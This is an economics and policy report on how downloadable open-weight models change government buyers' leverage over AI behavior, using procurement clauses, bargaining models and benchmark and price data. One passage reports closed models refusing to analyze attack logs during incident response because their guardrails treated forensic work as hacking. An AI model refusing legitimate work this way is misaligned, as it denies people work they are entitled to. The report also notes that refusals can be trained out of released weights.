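# Does the Availability of Open-Weight Models Weaken Buyers' Requirements on AI Behavior?

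## What buyers ask of AI models and what open weights change

Governments and large companies that buy AI models often impose behavioral requirements, which are conditions on what a model says, what it refuses, or what the buyer may use it for. The term excludes conditions on price, speed and data security. Buyers normally set these requirements in a contract with the developer, who wants the sale and controls the model. But developers such as Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have also published strong models that anyone can download, run and train further. A buyer who uses one of these models does not need the developer's agreement and gets no promise from the developer.

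In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told US federal agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into new contracts for language models. OMB issued these instructions under an executive order of July 2025.

The agency can buy from a developer that keeps its model on its own servers. In September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, reached a 27-month agreement with OpenAI for discounted access to ChatGPT models, according to *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (Jamison, 2026). An agency that buys this way can require neutrality in its order, make payment depend on it, and rely on the developer to supply a model that complies.

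An agency can also download a model and do the work itself. A year earlier, GSA (2025) had announced an arrangement with Meta covering Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. There was little to negotiate, which Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) attributed to the models already being free. GSA described its role as backend work, mainly checking that Llama met federal requirements. An agency that takes this option has its engineers train the model on examples of balanced answers, write its standing instructions and test the result, with no promise from Meta that the assistant will be neutral.

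### What is open in an open model

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone with the weights and some supporting code can run the model. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed cloud company's. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that turns input text into output text, possibly using pre-processing, several models and post-processing. If the agency's assistant starts answering questions about gun control differently one week, the agency cannot tell from outside whether the developer retrained the model or edited a filter.

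An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, usually without the training data or training code. A fully open model comes with all three. People often call both "open source", which hides the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as open-weight, along with most other publicly released models. GSA now makes the same distinction in its standard contract clause for AI, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Under the clause, a model is fully open only if its architecture, weights, code and datasets are all open to public inspection.

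In May 2026, after working with the Open Source Initiative, the G7's digital ministers approved a *Vision on AI openness* that classifies models by how open they are. It reserves "open weights" for models whose license permits any use, and uses "weights available" for those whose license bars some uses, such as commercial use or use in certain places. Two higher tiers also require the training code, and the top one requires the full training data. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, applies the scale to 68 prominent models and counts 28 closed models, 20 with open weights, 20 with weights available, and none in the higher tiers. Fully open models exist, including AI2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, but RedMonk left them out because they were not competitive with the rest. This report uses "open-weight" for both of the G7's lower tiers, since a buyer can download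 and alter the model in either case.

A buyer that has only the weights can keep its version of the model and continue training it. It cannot rebuild the model from a different mix of data or change the original training objective, because those experiments need materials that the developer kept. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, warns that an organization that relies on other people's releases may reach a "dead end" when the releases stop or no longer suit it. The agency can therefore correct a slant it finds in Llama but cannot look up where the slant came from.

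Re-tuning, also known as fine-tuning, is further training of a downloaded model to change its behavior. A derivative model is the result of re-tuning a model, merging its weights with another model's, compressing it to fit smaller machines, or similar steps. A host is a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it. A buyer who goes through a host therefore has a seller, but that seller didn't train the model.

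A usage restriction is a developer's limit on what customers may do with its model. Developers attach these to open-weight models as well as closed ones. OpenAI, for example, released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 license together with a usage policy. But restrictions are harder to enforce on open-weight models. A developer running its own service can update filters, monitor usage, cut off a customer or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains. Once people have the weights, they can copy, alter and share them without the developer's knowledge or influence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that if someone trains the refusals out of a released model, OpenAI cannot add protections afterwards or revoke access.

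### Who controls behavior at each layer

An assistant's answer to a political question depends on choices at several layers, and the person who controls one layer may have no control over the next.

In base training, the first stage, the developer chooses the data and pays for the computing, and anyone who downloads the model gets the result. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text, then used 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips to train the larger model. Few buyers could repeat a run of that size, even if they had the data.

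Later tuning shapes how the model behaves. At this stage OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of requests, to resist attempts to trick it, and to prioritize instructions by who gave them. The developer of a closed model decides how much of this behavior, if any, its customers may adjust. With open weights, the buyer can train the model further to behave differently.

Then comes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company divides authority here on its closed models. A small number of hard rules, mostly about catastrophic or physical harm and illegality, bind business customers and users alike. Everything else is a default that customers can change, and objectivity is one of the defaults, though only an explicit instruction overrides it. So the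 agency can steer a closed model's handling of politics a fair way, within bounds that OpenAI sets. (OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully match the specification.)

The gpt-oss models were trained to rank instructions in a similar way, with system messages at the top. Whoever runs the weights writes the system message, so an agency that runs gpt-oss on its own machines can give instructions with the priority that OpenAI reserves for itself on its own service. The refusals that OpenAI trained into the models remain until someone trains them out.

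Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are separate programs and are not included in the weights. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss warns that businesses using the model will in some settings have to build extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems.

A host, if there is one, can change every layer except base training. OMB's guidance reflects this by letting agencies ask vendors that did not develop the model what classifiers, system prompts, tuning or filters they have added. OMB also observes that less information is generally available the further a vendor is from the original developer. Many assistants use retrieval, which means they look up reference material and give it to the model along with the question. One-sided reference material can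 bias the answers of a balanced model. GSA's June 2026 draft of its clause listed retrieval, along with training data, fine-tuning and system prompts, as a route for ideological content, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

| Layer | Closed model | Open-weight model on the buyer's machines | Open-weight model through a host |
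|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Later tuning | Developer, who may let customers adjust some of it | Developer first, then the buyer | Developer first, then the host, or the buyer if the host allows it |
| System prompt | Developer sets the bounds, customer writes within them | Buyer | Host and buyer |
| Filters | Developer | Buyer, who has to supply them | Host, and the buyer for its own product |
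| Monitoring and shutdown | Developer | Buyer | Host |

### Four kinds of requirement

The agency's wish for neutrality is a requirement about the content and values of what the model says. OMB's two principles are the clearest current example, and the Department of Energy (2026) has included them in its own procurement guidance. GSA's final clause, effective October 19, 2026, is milder. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause calls for "reasonable efforts" by contractors to provide factual, objective answers that are open about uncertainty, and it drops most of the earlier language about ideology.

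Other requirements concern safety refusals. The buyer wants the model to keep declining dangerous requests, or at least wants to be told if that changes. The same GSA clause gives a contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. This duty to give notice does not require the model to refuse anything in particular.

A buyer may also want the opposite, freedom from the developer's restrictions. GSA's draft of March 2026 would have given the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA also wrote that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on a vendor's discretionary policies. The digital-rights group EFF objected that companies would have to switch off guardrails they thought necessary. Pullin and colleagues report that both provisions were gone by June. The Pentagon had reportedly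 made a similar demand of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* gives that dispute as background to the draft. One buyer can want both, as GSA did when, within eight months, it drafted a ban on refusals based on company policy and then issued a clause requiring that it be told about weaker guardrails.

The remaining kind covers documentation and testing. OMB has agencies request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about biased output. An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as results on paired prompts about political topics, or for a list of changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. GSA also reserves the right to run its own automated tests. Open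 weights help more with testing than with documentation. A buyer can test a downloaded model as thoroughly as it likes without permission, but if the developer never documented how it trained the model, no vendor is under contract to explain it.

### Three questions about any requirement

Whether open weights weaken a requirement depends on what the buyer wanted it to achieve. This involves three questions: whether the buyer gets the behavior for itself, whether the developer can refuse, and whether the requirement reaches other users (spillover). The answers differ in the agency's case, though people tend to treat the three as one question.

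If an agency gets its own assistant from a closed developer, the assistant will be neutral if the developer agrees to the terms and meets them, though a later update may undo this. If the agency downloads Llama instead, neutrality depends on what its own engineers can produce. The result could be better than the contract version, because they can tune the model toward the agency's own idea of neutrality and the copy will not change unless they change it. It could also be much worse, because an agency without the necessary staff or tests will be running a model with whatever slant it had when downloaded, with no vendor to ask for help.

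The contrast is sharper in the power to refuse. OpenAI can turn down an order or insist on its own wording, but Meta can't do either for a version of Llama that the agency already holds, provided the agency stays within the license. Meta still controls what it releases next. *Project Greenhouse* points out that nothing obliges the developer of an open-weight model to keep publishing improved versions on the same terms, so a developer that can't refuse the use of this year's model could regain that power with the next one.

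An agency's requirements are more likely to affect other users when it buys a closed model. If the closed developer meets the agency's terms by changing how it trains the one model it sells to everybody, banks, schools and private users get the change too, whether or not they wanted it. A contract doesn't guarantee this, because the developer could instead write a special system prompt for the agency, which nobody else would notice. But when the agency re-tunes its own copy of Llama, Meta has no reason to change anything, and other people see a difference only if the agency publishes its version and they adopt it. This matters little to a buyer who just wants a good assistant, but a lot to a government that wants to steer the market with its purchases. EFF calls that use of procurement time-honored and often appropriate, even though it objects to GSA's draft.

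The effect of open weights depends on what the buyer requires. A buyer who wants strict safety refusals can re-tune and filter its own copy to get them, but it can't stop others from downloading the same weights and removing the refusals. A buyer who wants to avoid a developer's restrictions can do so in an afternoon by downloading an open model. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), leading closed models refused to analyze the attack logs because their guardrails treated the forensic work as hacking, so the responders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The article's author works for Reflection, a company that signed an open letter in favor of open weights, and he chose the example to make a case. Still, the example shows that Hugging Face could get its analysis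 without any developer's consent, and that its choice did not loosen the closed models' guardrails for the next customer with the same problem.

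## Bargaining when the buyer can walk away to an open model

An agency that could run Llama on its own machines has a fallback when it asks OpenAI for a neutral assistant. If the two sides can negotiate the price freely, this fallback changes what the agency pays but not whether the contract includes a neutrality clause. Open-weight models affect the clause itself when other customers can leave too, when nobody can adjust the price or the wording, or when the developer must do the work before the price is settled.

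### One agency and one developer

Suppose the closed model is worth v to the agency before anyone does anything about neutrality. Meeting the requirement adds r to that value and costs the developer k. For simplicity, the developer has no other costs. The agency's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal, is an open model worth vₒ as downloaded. The agency's engineers can deliver a fraction q of what the requirement is worth, and tuning and hosting cost t. The outside option is therefore worth

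U = vₒ + q·r − t

This example uses v = 100, r = 20, k = 10, vₒ = 80, q = 0.7 and t = 15. These values are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. They make the outside option worth 80 + 14 − 15 = 79.

A contract creates 100 of value for the two sides to share without the clause, and 100 + 20 − 10 = 110 with it. So some price leaves both sides better off with the clause than without it, and the same holds whenever r is greater than k. U does not affect the comparison, because the agency gives up the same fallback whichever contract it signs.

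The option of using the open model lowers the price. The developer won't accept less than 10, its cost of meeting the requirement. The agency won't pay more than 41, because above that it would keep less than the 79 it could get from the open model. If they split the gains equally, they settle halfway, at 25.5, which leaves the agency with 94.5 and the developer with 15.5. Without the requirement, they would have settled at 10.5, and each would have been 5 worse off. If there were no open model, the agency would pay up to 120, and the halfway price would be 65. The open model therefore saves the agency 39.5, and the contract includes the requirement in both cases.

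A good fallback also can't secure a requirement that costs more than it is worth. If k were 30, a contract with the clause would create only 90. The agency would do better to drop the clause, pay 10.5 and keep 89.5, which is still more than the 79 from its fallback. So the buyer won't necessarily switch to an open model when a developer refuses a requirement. The agency leaves only if U exceeds the value of the best contract available, which is 110 when k is 10.

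The cost k covers everything the developer dislikes about a requirement. Tuning and testing cost money, and a change can also upset staff or conflict with what the developer thinks is right. A developer that objects strongly enough has a k higher than any buyer would pay, so it will refuse.

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that large sellers tend to lead to the rise of large buyers, such as grocery chains, which can bargain prices down. He called this ability to push back against powerful sellers countervailing power. An open model gives some of that power to a buyer of any size, because the threat to leave depends on having engineers and computers rather than on buying in bulk. But in this simple case the agency uses the power to get a lower price, much as the grocery chains did.

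### Does the price fall to 25.5 or only to 41?

Splitting the gains equally applies John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem. His solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the "status quo", which is what they get without agreement. At a price p, the agency gains 41 − p over its outside option and the developer gains p − 10. The product of these gains is largest when p is 25.5.

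This calculation treats the open model as the status quo, which may be wrong. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the theory, distinguishes three ways talks can fail: one side walks away, an outside event ends the talks, or the two sides disagree forever. Under the survey's rule for walking away, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than what that side would have got by continuing to bargain. In that case, that side gets exactly the value of its outside option and the other side gets the rest.

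The reasoning comes from a model in which the two sides take turns making offers and lose something with each round of delay. A threat to leave works only if the side making it would be better off leaving. With no alternative, the agency would expect half of the 110, or 55. Leaving is worth 79 to the agency, which is more than 55, so its threat is believable and the developer has to offer it 79. The developer has no reason to offer more, because the agency has no stronger threat, so the agency pays 41. Under this rule the open model caps the price, whereas under the equal split it lowers the midpoint.

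The two methods differ most when the open model is mediocre. In the table, only the open model's quality changes.

| Open model as downloaded (vₒ) | Outside option (U) | Price if the gains over U are split equally | Price under the outside-option rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None available | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| 50 | 49 | 40.5 | 65 |
| 80 | 79 | 25.5 | 41 |
| 95 | 94 | 18 | 26 |
| 115 | 114 | No sale | No sale |

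The developer meets the requirement in the first four rows. In the last row, the agency leaves and gets 70% of the requirement's value from its own engineers. An open model worth 50 saves the agency 24.5 under the equal split but nothing under the rule, because an agency that expects 55 from staying would never leave for 49.

The expected price depends on what the agency does while it negotiates. If it has no assistant during the talks and would have to break them off before tuning Llama, the rule applies and the price is 41. If it already runs a tuned Llama during the talks, it benefits from the open model for as long as the two sides disagree, so the open model is the status quo and 25.5 is the better prediction. Binmore and colleagues make the same point about strikes, where the status quo is what each side receives while the strike lasts.

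The equal split also applies if the main reason to settle is the risk that something outside the talks, such as a budget deadline, will end them and leave the agency with Llama. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied impatience and the risk of breakdown as separate reasons to settle in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. Both lead to a Nash solution, but the correct status quo to use depends on the reason.

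Neither price is very robust. According to the survey, small changes in procedure can alter the result a great deal, such as letting a side walk out right after the other rejects its offer. An agency that could credibly make a single final offer would pay 10, while a developer in that position would charge 41. The two sides would include the neutrality clause at any of these prices.

The cap of 41 has three parts: 20 for the closed model's advantage over the open one, 15 for tuning and hosting, and 6 for the part of the requirement that the agency's engineers can't deliver. Only the last part depends on what the requirement is. A buyer that wants fewer refusals may get nearly all of that from an open model, so it pays little extra for a closed developer's cooperation. A buyer with a demanding standard of neutrality pays more, because its engineers will fall further short of meeting it.

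This assumes that both sides know the numbers. If OpenAI thinks the agency's engineers can deliver only a fifth of the requirement, it will value the agency's outside option at 69 and may hold out for 51. The agency would then leave, even though both sides could have gained from a deal at 30. A trial run on Llama makes that mistake less likely if the agency can show OpenAI the results.

### Other customers can leave too

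So far, meeting the requirement has cost the developer 10, whatever open models are available. This assumption is reasonable if the developer can change the agency's assistant without changing anyone else's. If it sells one version to everybody, the cost depends on how other customers react to the change.

Suppose 5 of the 10 pays for tuning and testing, and the other 5 for discounts to customers who dislike the new behavior but have no better alternative. If good open models become available to those customers, some leave and the rest want bigger discounts, so the second part of the cost rises from 5 to 25. The total cost is then 30, which exceeds the benefit of 20, so the developer refuses. The agency keeps its own fallback and still gets a cheaper model, but it loses the clause because of customers who have no part in the negotiation.

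The developer can avoid this by making a separate version for the agency, as some developers have done for government customers. A separate version still costs 5 to tune and test, plus a fixed cost for running and updating a second model. It is worth making if the fixed cost is below 15, the requirement's value of 20 minus the 5 for tuning and testing. The table compares what the developer does when other customers cannot leave and when they can.

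| Fixed cost of a separate version | Other customers have no good alternative | Other customers can leave for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Separate version for the agency | Separate version for the agency |
| Between 5 and 15 | Changes the version everyone uses | Separate version for the agency |
| Above 15 | Changes the version everyone uses | Refuses |

In the middle row, the developer meets the contract in full and the agency gets its neutral assistant in both cases, but open models remove the spillover to schools and banks.

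Spillover is more likely when other customers welcome the change. If they would pay more for a neutral assistant, the developer earns more by changing the shared version and has less reason to make a separate one.

Unlike in the simple model, size helps the buyer here. Three agencies with the same requirement can share one separate version, which needs the 5 of tuning and testing only once, so together they can justify a fixed cost of up to 55. This is a practical argument for a common government clause, though such a clause can cause its own problems.

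### Prices and clauses that nobody can change

The basic result assumes that the agency can pay extra for the clause. An agency that orders at a price GSA has already negotiated for the whole government may not be able to. When the price is fixed, the agency's option of switching to an open model can determine whether the developer meets the requirement.

Suppose the list price is 30 and meeting the requirement again costs the developer 10. With no open model available, the agency would buy even without the clause, since it would keep 70 rather than nothing. The developer knows this, so it refuses the clause and saves the 10. With the open model available, the agency would reject that offer, because it can get 79 by switching. The developer therefore accepts the clause, which leaves the agency with 90 and the developer with 20 instead of a lost sale.

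The threat to switch works only at list prices between 21 and 41. Above 41, the agency leaves whatever the developer does. Below 21, the closed model is cheap enough that the agency would stay without the clause, so the developer can refuse it without losing the sale. A deep discount can therefore remove an agency's leverage over the model's behavior. If the agency pays 15, it keeps 85 without the clause, and OpenAI has no reason to believe a threat to switch to Llama.

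When the cost was 30, the agency did best to drop the requirement. If procurement rules forbid this, the agency must choose between a contract with the clause, worth 90 to the two sides together, and the open model, worth 79. The contract is still worth more, so the developer meets a requirement that free bargaining would have dropped, at a price between 30 and 41. The two sides are jointly 10 worse off than without the rule, but a government might accept that loss if it cares about effects beyond this purchase.

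Open models limit the reach of such a rule. Once the cost goes above 41, no price works and the agency has to use the open model. Without an open model, the sale would still go through until the cost reached 120. A buyer's fallback therefore weakens its requirement on a closed developer most directly when the clause is mandatory. The agency can still tune its own copy of the open model, but it gives up a closed model that would have been worth more to it.

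### Work that comes before the price

The basic result also assumes that the two sides agree on a price before the developer does the work. But the developer often has to decide how to train a model long before it negotiates with an agency. By the time they negotiate, the developer has already spent k and can't use it to justify a higher price.

Under an equal split, neutrality worth 20 to the agency raises the developer's price by only 10. If building it in costs 12, the developer won't do it, even though the benefit exceeds the cost. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds the same problem in a fuller model. One developer sells access to several competing companies, which bear the cost when the model gives bad advice or produces toxic text. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each company. Because it receives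 only part of the benefit, it may spend less than the companies would together be willing to pay for. Tsoy covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks, and suggests open-weight models as an extension.

A good open model can solve this problem if the outside-option rule applies. The agency then gets 79 whether or not the developer has done the extra work. The developer gets 21 for the ordinary model and 41 for the neutral one, so it keeps all 20 of the value the work adds and will do the work if it costs less than that. Under the equal split, an open model does not change this incentive. When the developer has to act first, the pricing method therefore affects behavior as well as price.

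*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models how a bargain over revenue affects the work done after it. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model and a "specialist" adapts it to some field. They first agree on how to share the revenue, then the generalist invests, then the specialist does. Each works harder for a larger share, so the split affects how good the product is. Even a generalist who could dictate terms may leave something for the specialist, who would otherwise have no reason to improve the model. If each side's costs rise with the square of its effort, and the generalist's costs are twice the specialist's for the same effort, the generalist does best by taking two-thirds of the revenue.

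So in the agency's case, a price cut may not only move money from OpenAI to the government but also lead OpenAI to invest less in the model, if its share of the gains falls far enough. But *Fine-Tuning Games* doesn't model a behavioral requirement. The developer and the specialist improve a single quality, performance, and each gets zero if they fail to agree, unless stated otherwise. The specialist has no open model to turn to, though a higher payoff from disagreement could represent one.

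A later paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), comes closer. It adds safety as a second quality and lets a regulator set a minimum level for the generalist, the specialist or both. A weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two sides share equally, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 0.5 and the product reaches 1.0. If the specialist must deliver a product with safety of at least 0.9, the generalist can stop working on safety, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 0.9 alone and will still make a small profit. Safety then falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and the generalist is better off.

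The minimum in that paper comes from a regulator, but a buyer who puts a requirement only on the contractor that adapts a model could get the same response. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimums for both the developer and the contractor avoid it. The effect may also depend on their assumptions. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level never reduces investment, and Tsoy attributes the difference to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. The concern applies less to a model like Llama, because if Meta receives none of the revenue from the agency's assistant, that revenue was never a reason for it to invest.

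### Developers can change the outside option

The developer partly controls the agency's cost of switching, t. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study an established developer (the incumbent), a company that builds an application on its model (the deployer), and a rival developer (the entrant) whose model arrives in a second period. At the start, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee and how open to be. Openness here is a scale that includes documentation, tools and license rights as well as weights.

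More openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. It also makes switching easier, because the deployer can reuse some of the published material with the entrant's model. But as the deployer works with the incumbent's model, it gains experience that is useful only with that model, which gives it a reason to stay. The deployer stays if this experience helps it at least as much as the published material would help it switch.

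The incumbent's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is. When learning is weak, the incumbent charges the high fee, opens up fully and accepts that the deployer will leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When learning is stronger, it moves to Defend, keeping the high fee but restricting openness so that the deployer stays. When learning is stronger still, it moves to Dominate, charging the low fee to encourage use. The deployer then builds up so much experience that the incumbent can be fairly open as well.

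A rule that forces full openness can backfire under Dominate. Because the deployer will leave regardless of what the incumbent does, the incumbent has no reason to keep its early fee low. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if the harm from the higher fee outweighs the benefit of easier switching later. With their illustrative values (including a high fee of 2.5 and a low fee of 0.5) and a learning strength of 0.26, their formulas imply that the deployer's early work on adaptation falls from 5.4 to 3.1, its later work rises from 13.6 to 14.1, and total welfare drops by about 3%.

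The trap occurs in the model, but only over a small range at these values. Dominate covers learning strengths from about 0.237 to 0.267, the highest the analysis allows, and within that range the rule reduces welfare only above about 0.257. Below that, the gain from easier switching outweighs the loss. The rule raises welfare under Defend and changes nothing under Harvest, where the incumbent is already fully open. The trap can disappear if the deployer can take enough of its experience to another model.

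Xu and colleagues don't model behavioral requirements either. In their model, the incumbent posts its fee instead of bargaining, the entrant always charges the low fee, and the two base models are equally capable. Their point about switching costs still applies to the agency. If two years of working with ChatGPT raise the agency's cost of moving to Llama from 15 to 25, its outside option falls from 79 to 69, and the most it would pay rises from 41 to 51. A cheap introductory deal could be an attempt to raise switching costs in this way, although Xu and colleagues note that marketing or differences in capability can produce a similar pattern. The agency can protect itself by keeping its test questions and reference material in a form that works with any model.

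The quality of the open model also depends on a developer's decision to release it. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) models a developer that chooses how open to be based on the revenue share it can negotiate. The developer opens fully if its share would be zero, and stays fully closed if its model performs well and its share is moderate. With a very large share, it may choose partial openness, because making a weak model easier to adapt increases the revenue to be shared. A developer with a strong model and a moderate share therefore has little reason to release the open model the agency would fall back on. That model has to come from developers who expect to earn less by staying closed.

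## How close open-weight models are and who uses them

The bargaining example assumed that an open model was worth 80 to the agency when the closed one was worth 100. Whether that is realistic depends on the work. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are about as good as closed ones at building web pages and a few months behind on broad measures of ability, but they are much worse at finding facts scattered through very long documents. Businesses have moved a lot of work to open-weight models since 2025. Estimates of the share moved range from 11% to 79%, mainly because the sources count different things at different dates.

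### The gap in months and in points

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines test results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap varies by model. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on April 20, and it scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6, and it scored 158.2.

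Epoch's margins of error are wide enough that its range for Kimi K2.6, which goes up to 159.3, overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5, which starts at 155.4. The trend is also unclear. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of three months and 7 points, so the gap had grown slightly by May. By September 1 it was down to 5 points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla adds that the gap "resets every release cycle," narrowing when an open developer releases a model and widening again with the next closed release.

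More recent results cover narrower skills, and open models do worse on them. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag at about 7 months for visual and spatial reasoning (September 2026) and 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity (October). In August, a UK government institute had estimated 4 to 7 months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Despite the lag, the open-weight model that Epoch ranks highest for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

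A lag in months can understate what a buyer gives up, because it measures how long ago some closed model first reached the open model's score. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. That matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, so an agency choosing a model that month would have seen a gap of 9 points. By September 1, the gap was 3 points on a slightly later version of the index, according to Mozilla. Closed models held the top four places and open models the next four.

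Mozilla also converted the lag into hours of work, using data from the evaluator METR. METR estimates a model's time limit, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model fails half the time. Mozilla found that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that the closed models' limit doubles every 5.5 months, so the closed limit is about 1.74 times the open one (2^(4.4/5.5)). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a limit of about 12 hours, so a comparable open model's limit would be about 7 hours.

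Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the hours are out of date, but the ratio may still be a fair guide. Mozilla also found that the open models' limit was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch found that the gap widened slightly between October and May, which is a reason to doubt that they will catch up that soon.

### Where open models match closed ones and where they trail

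Mozilla's task-by-task comparison mostly pits Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, against closed rivals.

| Work | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Website and interface code | Kimi K3, first on its debut | All ranked below K3 |
| Multi-step work in a computer terminal | Kimi K3, 88.3 | OpenAI's Sol, 88.8 |
| Resolving real software problems | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Fable 5, 86.6 |
| Professional knowledge work | Kimi K3 | Fable 5, ahead by 92 Elo points |
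| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89% |

The website ranking is based on head-to-head votes by developers who did not know which model had written which page. By the usual Elo formula, a 92-point lead means graders would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's about 63% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but K3 would still win more than a third of the comparisons. The difference on long documents is far larger.

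Mozilla acknowledges that vendors ran most of these tests themselves. Mozilla also advocates for open models, and it announced the first edition of its report with the advice to be "owners, not renters". More recently, Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, tested models on coding tasks from its own engineers' work. In November 2026, three of the top ten models were open-weight, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3 each completed 93.1% of the tasks, compared with 89.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Databricks earns money from hosting open models, but it also hosts closed ones.

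The analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. In early 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek's R1 model attracted a lot of attention, but they say nobody used it for economically valuable work.

If the agency wants an assistant that answers short questions from the public, an open model's value may be closer to 95 than 80. Mozilla says open models match or beat closed ones in several areas, including instruction-following and general knowledge. If the assistant has to read a thousand pages of regulations before answering, the agency would give up much more by choosing an open model. None of these tests measures political neutrality or how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, so the agency would have to test for those itself.

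### Prices

Mozilla compares the best open model with two closed models on score and price. On Artificial Analysis's index, the open model was 3 points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much. It was 2 points behind Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. These figures imply that the closed leader scored one point more than Fable 5 at about half the price, so how much a buyer saves by switching depends on which closed model it would otherwise have bought. A buyer that runs the model itself also has to pay for machines and engineers, which the price per token doesn't include.

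Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold over 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so this measures the price of an old standard of quality, and a buyer who always wants the newest model will not have seen prices fall nearly that much. Mozilla's first edition gave a wider range for open models alone, with prices falling 6- to 50-fold in three years, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

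On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price increase for an open model. Customers who dislike the new price can look for another host, which they couldn't do with a closed model sold only by its developer. OpenRouter, which gives customers a single connection to models from dozens of developers, went from 78 hosts to 131 within a year, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), and several hosts often compete to serve the same model.

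The increase also matters less to some customers. Agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, send much more text than they receive. Input made up 99% of the tokens they used on OpenRouter in October. Output's share of the bill is still larger than its share of tokens, because an output token costs on average 28 times as much as an input token that the host has already stored.

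The average price per token on OpenRouter fell 84% between early January and late November 2026. Much of that drop could come from customers choosing cheaper models and agents resending stored text, so it does not show that any given model became 84% cheaper. On the gateway run by Vercel, a web hosting company, the average price rose almost 20% in May and stayed flat in June (Vercel, *AI Gateway Production Index*, 2026), then fell 23.2% in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026).

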